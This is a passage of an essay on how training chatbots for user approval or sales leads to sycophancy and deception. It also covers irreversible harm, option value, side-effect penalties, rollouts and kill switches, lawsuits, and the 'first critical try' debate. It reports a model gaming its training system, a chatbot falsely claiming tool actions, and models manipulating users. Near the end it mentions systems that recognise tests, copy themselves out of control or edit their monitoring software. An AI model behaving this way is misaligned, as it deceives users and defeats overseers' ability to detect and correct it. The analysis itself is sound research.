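| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou summarise the harm as relative increases, such as a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media. That figure is for Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, a serious increase. But Llama's 14% rise in deceptive sales pitches amounts to about three more deceptive pitches per 1,000, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. The headline figures also pair a 6.3% gain in sales from the first training method with a 14% rise in deception from the second.

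The simulated audience saw only the messages and couldn't check them against the product description, so the model faced no penalty for making up details, whereas real customers can return products. When El and Zou showed Llama's pitches to real people, participants chose the trained version's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't show whether falsehoods were the reason. The results suggest that training for market success often increases deception somewhat, even when the model is instructed to be honest.

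### Is user approval to blame?

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) casts some doubt on the claim that people's approval makes models sycophantic. It measured three open models at each stage of training, using three tests of sycophancy. Before the models were trained on preferences between answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were just afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. However, these models learned from fixed sets of examples, not from continuing thumbs-up ratings by their own users, so the finding doesn't rule out that the signal OpenAI added increased sycophancy.

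Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, asked whether people prefer agreeable answers. In three public sets of human choices, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this difference came from cases where the user was right, so agreeing was appropriate.

A reward's weak preference for agreeable answers can still matter when training selects strongly for high reward. If agreeableness correlates at only 0.1 with the reward, picking the highest-reward answer from 10 raises average agreeableness by about 0.15 standard deviations, and picking from 1,000 raises it by 0.32. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) develops a theory of this amplification and finds that measuring how much the reward favours agreement predicts whether a model will become more or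 less agreeable. A company could make that measurement before training.

Whose approval a company uses also matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much people preferred answers that agreed with users' unfounded claims about moral or personal matters. The preference was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, but −2.3 points in a dataset collected from annotators in five countries to study diverse values. Chatbot Arena later became LM Arena, the leaderboard OpenAI watched closely while developing GPT-4o.

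Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. This was the largest effect in the study, and it did not come from training. Memory features also give a model information about the user, although OpenAI said in 2025 that it had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy.

### Launch rules and business goals since 2025

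After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, to give testers' impressions more weight, and to add sycophancy tests. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. These changes address the right failure, but OpenAI did not say how strong a tester's objection must be to stop a launch. Other companies combine user signals with separate checks. Han and colleagues recommend using predicted Love reactions to approve new models only in combination with tests of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, and Cursor runs a set of evaluations before each release.

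OpenAI also changed its stated aim. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company cares less about time spent than about whether people get what they came for. The company still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. HH had done well on daily returns, so this measure should be paired with one that flattery can't raise.

Business pressure soon pushed the other way. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman called for "better use of user signals" and more personalisation. OpenAI says it has adjusted its training so that feedback doesn't have too much influence.

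Some users did want the flattering model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5 in August 2025, protests led it to bring the old model back for subscribers. Fortune (2026) reported new protests before its final retirement in February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it each day. A company can't dismiss these users as noise in its metric, but their approval doesn't settle whether the model is good for them.

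Advertising brings in paying customers whose interests differ from the user's. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) notes that OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes them as labelled units below the answers shown to some users on the free and cheaper plans. This keeps the adverts out of the answers.

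Experiments show that, without that separation, chatbots could describe sponsored products more favourably than others. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots told to promote sponsored books used superlatives and emotional language about them far more often than about other books, which they tended to describe with caveats. The descriptions hardly differed when the sponsored books were among the options but the chatbot had no instruction to persuade. The bias came from the operator's instruction, so this is a conflict of interest rather than a proxy failure. El and Zou's results suggest that a chatbot trained on sales could develop some bias without such an instruction.

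Users can partly defend themselves against sponsored recommendations, but only if they know they need to. *Just Ask for a Table* tested short requests that people can add to their own prompts. Across ten open models, the most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47.

### How a chatbot differs from a feed

A chatbot can praise a business plan that no one else has seen and adapt the praise as you reply, whereas a feed can only flatter you with something that somebody has already posted. Unlike a ranking model, a chatbot can also use tools. Cursor's model exploited the way its training system handled broken commands, and the booking chatbot made false claims about what its tool had done.

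Shah's objection that recommenders don't make new plans has less force here, because language models can work through new problems and many companies now use them as agents on long tasks. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, harmful habits learned in one setting often carried over to others, so the models weren't only repeating answers that had worked. When models could write out their reasoning before replying, they sometimes described manipulating the user, and nearly always described it as being for the user's own good.

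None of this shows a chatbot planning a long campaign to win someone's approval. Training rewarded each of these tricks many times, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps and saw no more harm than in conversations of one or two, though they suspect their training method was too weak to exploit the extra length. Better methods for training on long conversations would remove that obstacle, and companies that want users to return next month have a reason to develop them.

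## Harm that cannot be undone

OpenAI took about a day to replace a flattering version of GPT-4o with an earlier one, but it couldn't undo whatever people had already done on the flattering version's advice. Irreversible harm is damage that remains after a company withdraws the change that caused it. It is easy to confuse with harm that is merely large, delayed or expensive to repair.

In October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. The outage affected billions of people, but nearly everything worked again by the next day. The harm from Google's search ads was delayed, since people took months to learn to ignore them, but people become willing to click again when the ads improve. The harm from Snapchat's redesign in early 2018 was hard to repair. Daily users fell from 191 million to 186 million within two quarters, and although the company soon reversed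 parts of the redesign, the number didn't pass its old level until the second quarter of 2019.

A rollback restores only the software. In August 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people for researchers, replacing their names with numbers. AOL took the file down within days, but others had already copied it, and The New York Times identified one of the people from her searches.

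Markets don't always recover either. LittleThings, a publisher of cheerful stories that depended on Facebook for its readers, closed in February 2018, and about 100 people lost their jobs. It blamed a change in Facebook's ranking that, by its own account, had cut its unpaid traffic by about 75%. If Facebook had restored the old ranking a month later, the publisher would already have closed.

Habits are harder to classify as reversible or permanent. The Chinese video platform's sleep reminders were still raising late-night use two months later, and the data don't show whether use ever returned to normal. Death is the clearest case of irreversible harm, and several current lawsuits allege that a chatbot contributed to a death.

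Taken literally, the definition covers almost any harm, since a shop that lost six hours of orders in the 2021 outage never got those hours back. The practical test is how much damage remains after the company has withdrawn the change and repaired what it can.

### The value of waiting

Economists studied irreversible decisions before software companies ran experiments. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much people will come to value it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. People can't restore the old forest once they build the road. Keeping the forest therefore has an extra value, because it lets them decide whether to build later, using what they learn in the meantime. The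 OECD calls this quasi-option value and says it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

Suppose a launch has a 90% chance of gaining a company 1 million dollars and a 10% chance of losing it 20 million for good. Launching is worth $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 20 = -1.1$ million on average, so the company should drop the idea unless it can find out more. A test costs 0.1 million and detects the bad case with probability $d$. If the test never raises a false alarm, and the company launches whenever it finds nothing wrong, the plan is worth

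$$V(d) = 0.9 - 0.1 \times 20\,(1-d) - 0.1 = 2d - 1.2$$

in millions of dollars. A test that always detects the bad case makes the idea worth 0.8 million. One that detects it half the time gives −0.2 million, which is worse than dropping the idea, and the break-even point is 60%. Passing the weaker test lowers the chance of disaster only from 10% to about 5.3%, and at that level a launch still loses money on average.

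Short A/B tests are poor at detecting slow harm. If the damage takes three months to appear, a two-week test has almost no chance of detecting it, however many users take part. A team may still find a clean result reassuring, because clean results have been reliable for crashes and other fast failures.

Henry's main result is a proof that people who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Suppose the possible loss is 5 million instead of 20 million. Launching at once is worth 0.4 million on average, so a team that looks only at that average will launch, even though running the perfect test first is worth 0.8 million.

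If the company could withdraw the bad version after losing only 1 million, launching without a test would also be worth 0.8 million. So a company that can reverse changes quickly can sensibly launch many it has barely examined. The danger is that it keeps doing this with changes it can't reverse.

The 1974 analysis doesn't fit product tests exactly. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. A product team that only waits learns little, because most of what it wants to know depends on how users react. It may have to cause a little harm to learn about that harm. If 1% of users take part in the test and the loss is proportional to the number exposed, the loss in the bad case is 0.2 million instead of 20 million, or 0.02 million on average. That is small for the company, though not necessarily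 for the people in the test. Some losses also aren't proportional to the number exposed, as when AOL could not recall its file once a few people had copied it.

A gradual rollout also differs from the all-or-nothing choice in the simplest models. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) found that some conclusions about option value need modifying when there are many possible levels of development. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognised, including whenever information becomes more valuable as people keep more flexibility. The case for caution can fail for someone who strongly prefers benefits to be spread evenly over time, since waiting means giving up some benefits now.

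### Penalties for closing off options

Alignment researchers want AI agents to avoid irreversible damage that nobody thought to list in advance. One approach is to penalise an agent for closing off possibilities. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures how easily an agent in state $\tilde{s}$ could get to another state $s$:

$$R_\gamma(\tilde{s};s) = \max_\pi E\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(\tilde{s};s)}\right]$$

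Here $\pi$ is a way of acting, $N_\pi$ is the number of steps it takes to reach $s$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a state one step away scores 0.9, a state two steps away scores 0.81, and a state that the agent can never reach scores zero. The penalty is the reachability the agent has lost, averaged over all states, compared with a baseline in which it did nothing.

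Suppose an app has either an old or a new layout, and its users' data is either private or public. Switching the layout takes one step in either direction. Publishing the data also takes one step, but it cannot be undone. The app starts with the old layout and private data. The penalty for switching the layout is 0.0475, because the two states with the old layout are each one step further away. The penalty for publishing the data is 0.475, ten times as much, because the two states with private data can no longer be reached.

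As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the measure becomes the probability of ever reaching a state, so the penalty for changing the layout disappears and the penalty for publishing rises to 0.5. The choice of $\gamma$ therefore determines whether the agent avoids only irreversible changes or also those that are slow to reverse. A variant that gives partial credit for getting close to a lost state would suit products better, since users never return to exactly where they were.

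The comparison with doing nothing is important because a simpler penalty, for making the starting state unreachable, would give the agent a reason to stop other people from changing things. The simpler penalty would also stop working after the first irreversible step. An agent that had to break one vase would already have incurred the full penalty, so breaking ten more would not increase it.

Attainable utility preservation, a method from Alexander Turner and colleagues, asks how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals:

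$$\text{penalty} \propto \sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do at goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The absolute value makes gains in ability count as well as losses. An agent that gave itself permission to message every user would therefore incur a penalty before it sent any messages.

Researchers have tested both methods mostly in small simulated worlds, where a program can work out what the agent could still do. No company has comparable information about which states of mind its users can return from. The penalties also don't account for who bears a loss or how much it matters, unless the designers choose states or goals that reflect this.

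Safe exploration addresses the related problem that an agent learning by trial and error can make mistakes that prevent it from learning any further. A drone learning to land, for example, may destroy itself in a crash. Researchers let agents practise in simulation, confine them to situations with a known way to recover, or have a person block dangerous actions. Another method limits the expected damage during training, but it gives weak protection against catastrophes, because one that is rare enough barely raises the average.

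### Rollouts, switches and doors

A staged rollout is a form of safe exploration. It works very well for failures that appear quickly, but slower harms can go undetected through every stage. LinkedIn's rollouts used to take about 24 days. At that pace, a harm that took 60 days of use to appear would be discovered only after everyone had been using the feature for at least five weeks.

Many companies also build kill switches, settings that turn a feature off immediately without anyone installing new software. A switch or a rollback is only useful if it works in an emergency. In August 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than 460 million dollars. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that staff had put new code on seven servers but missed an eighth, where the update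 set off an old, unused function. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old function there too and increased the losses.

A company can use a long-term holdback group to observe what would have happened without a change, which an agent with a side-effect penalty has to predict. For example, the company might keep 5% of its users on the old version for a year. But the comparison reveals only harms that the company measures, and by the end of the year the other 95% have lived with the change.

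None of these practices identifies the launches that need extra care. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, suggested a way to do so in a letter to shareholders published in 2016. He called decisions that are hard or impossible to reverse "one-way doors", and said a company should make them slowly and after much consultation. Most decisions are "two-way doors", which capable individuals or small groups should make quickly. Bezos was mainly worried that large companies treat ordinary decisions as one-way doors and become slow. He acknowledged some survivorship bias in this view, because companies that habitually rushed through one-way doors would have failed before they grew large.

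The rule doesn't cover how to recognise a one-way door, but the alignment work can help with this even without its mathematics. A reviewer can ask what the company, its users and its suppliers can do today that they couldn't do again if the change were launched and then withdrawn. They would lose nothing from a new button colour, but if a feature made private profiles searchable, removing it wouldn't let people keep those profiles from anyone who had already copied them.

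Overall, product teams have more to teach here than alignment researchers do. Rollouts, switches and holdbacks have worked in products used by hundreds of millions of people, and AI developers can use all of them when they release a model or give an agent new permissions. From research on side-effect penalties, product teams have so far gained a good question for launch reviews, a useful but much smaller contribution.

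### Harm to one user in 100,000

A change can help the average user and gravely harm a few. Suppose it is worth one dollar to each user but does 50,000 dollars' worth of damage to one in 100,000. The average effect is a gain of 50 cents, so the change would pass a launch rule based on averages. On a platform with 400 million users, 4,000 people would suffer the damage. Whether many small gains can justify a few grave losses is a moral question, and a company that follows such a rule settles it without discussing it.

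The company may not even know that it faces this choice. If the harm never occurs without the change, and staff would recognise it at once, 300,000 people have to use the new version for a 95% chance of seeing a single case. Usually the harm also happens for other reasons, and then the company needs a comparison. Let $p$ be the rate without the change and $h$ the added risk, here one in 100,000. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

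$$n = \frac{7.85\,(2p+h)}{h^2}$$

people.

| Rate without the change | People needed in each group | Extra people harmed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.4 million | 24 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16.5 million | 165 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 158 million | 1,580 |

Global suicide rates are roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year, which is close to the middle row. A test that could detect one additional death per 100,000 users would need around 15 million people in each group for a year. About 150 people in the group that received the change would die because of it before the company had a result, so nobody could justify running the test. Companies also rarely observe outcomes of this kind, because most product data doesn't distinguish users who have died from those who have lost interest.

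A test needs fewer people if it measures a more common warning sign instead of the harm itself. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A test could detect a 10% rise in that rate with about 1.1 million people in each group. But the rate is a proxy, and it could fall because fewer people were in distress or because people had stopped confiding in the chatbot.

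Medicine has the same difficulty, since a trial with 3,000 patients will almost certainly miss a side effect that affects one in 100,000. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after they approve a drug, and specialists examine individual cases. Product companies could do this too, and chatbot companies are unusually well placed to because the conversation records what their product contributed. Although a reviewer can't tell from a transcript whether the person would have come to harm anyway, they can tell whether the chatbot encouraged a dangerous plan. A company has reason to correct that even if the statistics show no increase in harm.

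### What courts have decided

Unlike experiments, lawsuits start with the person who was harmed. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in a social media addiction case. It was the first of thousands of similar lawsuits to go to trial. According to Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026), the jury found that the companies had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms and should have warned that their products could harm young users. The jury awarded a 20-year-old woman $6 million.

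A Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), so the finding may not be final. A second Los Angeles trial, about two teenagers with depression, anxiety and eating disorders, ended in settlements during jury selection in November. The companies deny the allegations in these cases and point to the tools they provide for parents.

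The largest case ended in a settlement, with no finding about harm. Dozens of US states accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children and of hiding this from the public. Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial* reports that a federal judge mostly refused both sides' requests to decide the case without a trial, which let the allegations proceed without establishing that they were true. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states about a week after the trial began in August.

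The sum is about 8% of Meta's revenue in 2025. Meta also agreed to a hard cap on children's daily use, pauses during use, no push notifications during school hours on weekdays, and limits on features such as "like" counts. These terms restrict the product directly, without requiring anyone to detect a rare harm in a metric first, which is sensible given the numbers in the table above. They may not improve children's mental health, but a company could test whether they do.

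The cases about chatbots are at an earlier stage. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main allegation is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The states allege that the chatbot promoted, assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and make them dependent.

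Families have also brought claims. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of them, accuses OpenAI of negligence resulting in the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that someone with a character like his was going to suffer. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports another case, in which parents allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. The courts have yet to rule on these allegations.

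The Los Angeles verdict and the experiments on feeds, which found no effect on adults' average well-being, can both be right. The jury judged what two companies' products did to one woman who says she became addicted as a child, while the experiments measured averages among adults over a few months. The verdict can't be used to estimate how many people feeds have harmed, because lawyers choose which cases to bring and a jury that hears one case learns little about the users who were unharmed or better off.

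Litigation is also a slow way to correct a product. The states sued Meta in 2023 and settled in 2026. The money may compensate people and deter other companies, but the children in the original complaint were three years older by the time of the settlement.

### A second attempt

A company that launches a bad feature can usually try again, but after some AI failures, developers might not be able to. A very capable system could copy itself out of its developers' control, or people could come to depend on one so heavily that they no longer dared to turn it off.

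Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in a 2022 essay that developers will have to align a dangerously capable system on the "first critical try", because after a failure nobody will be left to try again. On this view, experience with ordinary products is a poor guide and perhaps a harmful one, because developers survived their past failures and could respond to them, and so learned to launch a product, watch for problems and repair them.

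Arithmetic supports part of this argument. A company whose launches fail one time in a hundred has an excellent record if it can recover from each failure. If any failure is final, its chance of surviving 100 launches is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Tests would also have to be better. In the earlier example, a test had to detect the bad case 60% of the time to be worth relying on. If the possible loss were $20 billion instead of $20 million, the test would have to detect the bad case 99.96% of the time. Nobody can currently show that a safety test for AI is that reliable.

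The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that developers can learn from earlier failures even if they have to succeed on the first critical try. They can study weaker systems, whose failures they can still correct, and deliberately provoke the failures they fear. Developers have been able to correct most AI failures so far, including GPT-4o's flattery.

They disagree mainly about whether weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones. The flattery was easy to see, but a system that could recognise a test and had a reason to pass it might give no such warning. A long record of successful rollbacks would then be poor evidence about that system because it came from weaker ones, as in extremal Goodhart failure.

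Product teams' experience is better evidence about how to act while correction is still possible. Knight Capital's losses are a reason for AI developers to rehearse shutting a system down before they need to. Holdbacks are a reason to keep doing some important work without the new system, so that people can compare the results and still know how to do the work. Bezos's rule is a reason to judge even a small code change by the options it removes. For example, letting an AI agent edit the software that monitors it might look like a minor permissions change in a launch review. The team could restore the old setting in seconds, but it might not know it needed to if the agent had already altered the monitoring software.
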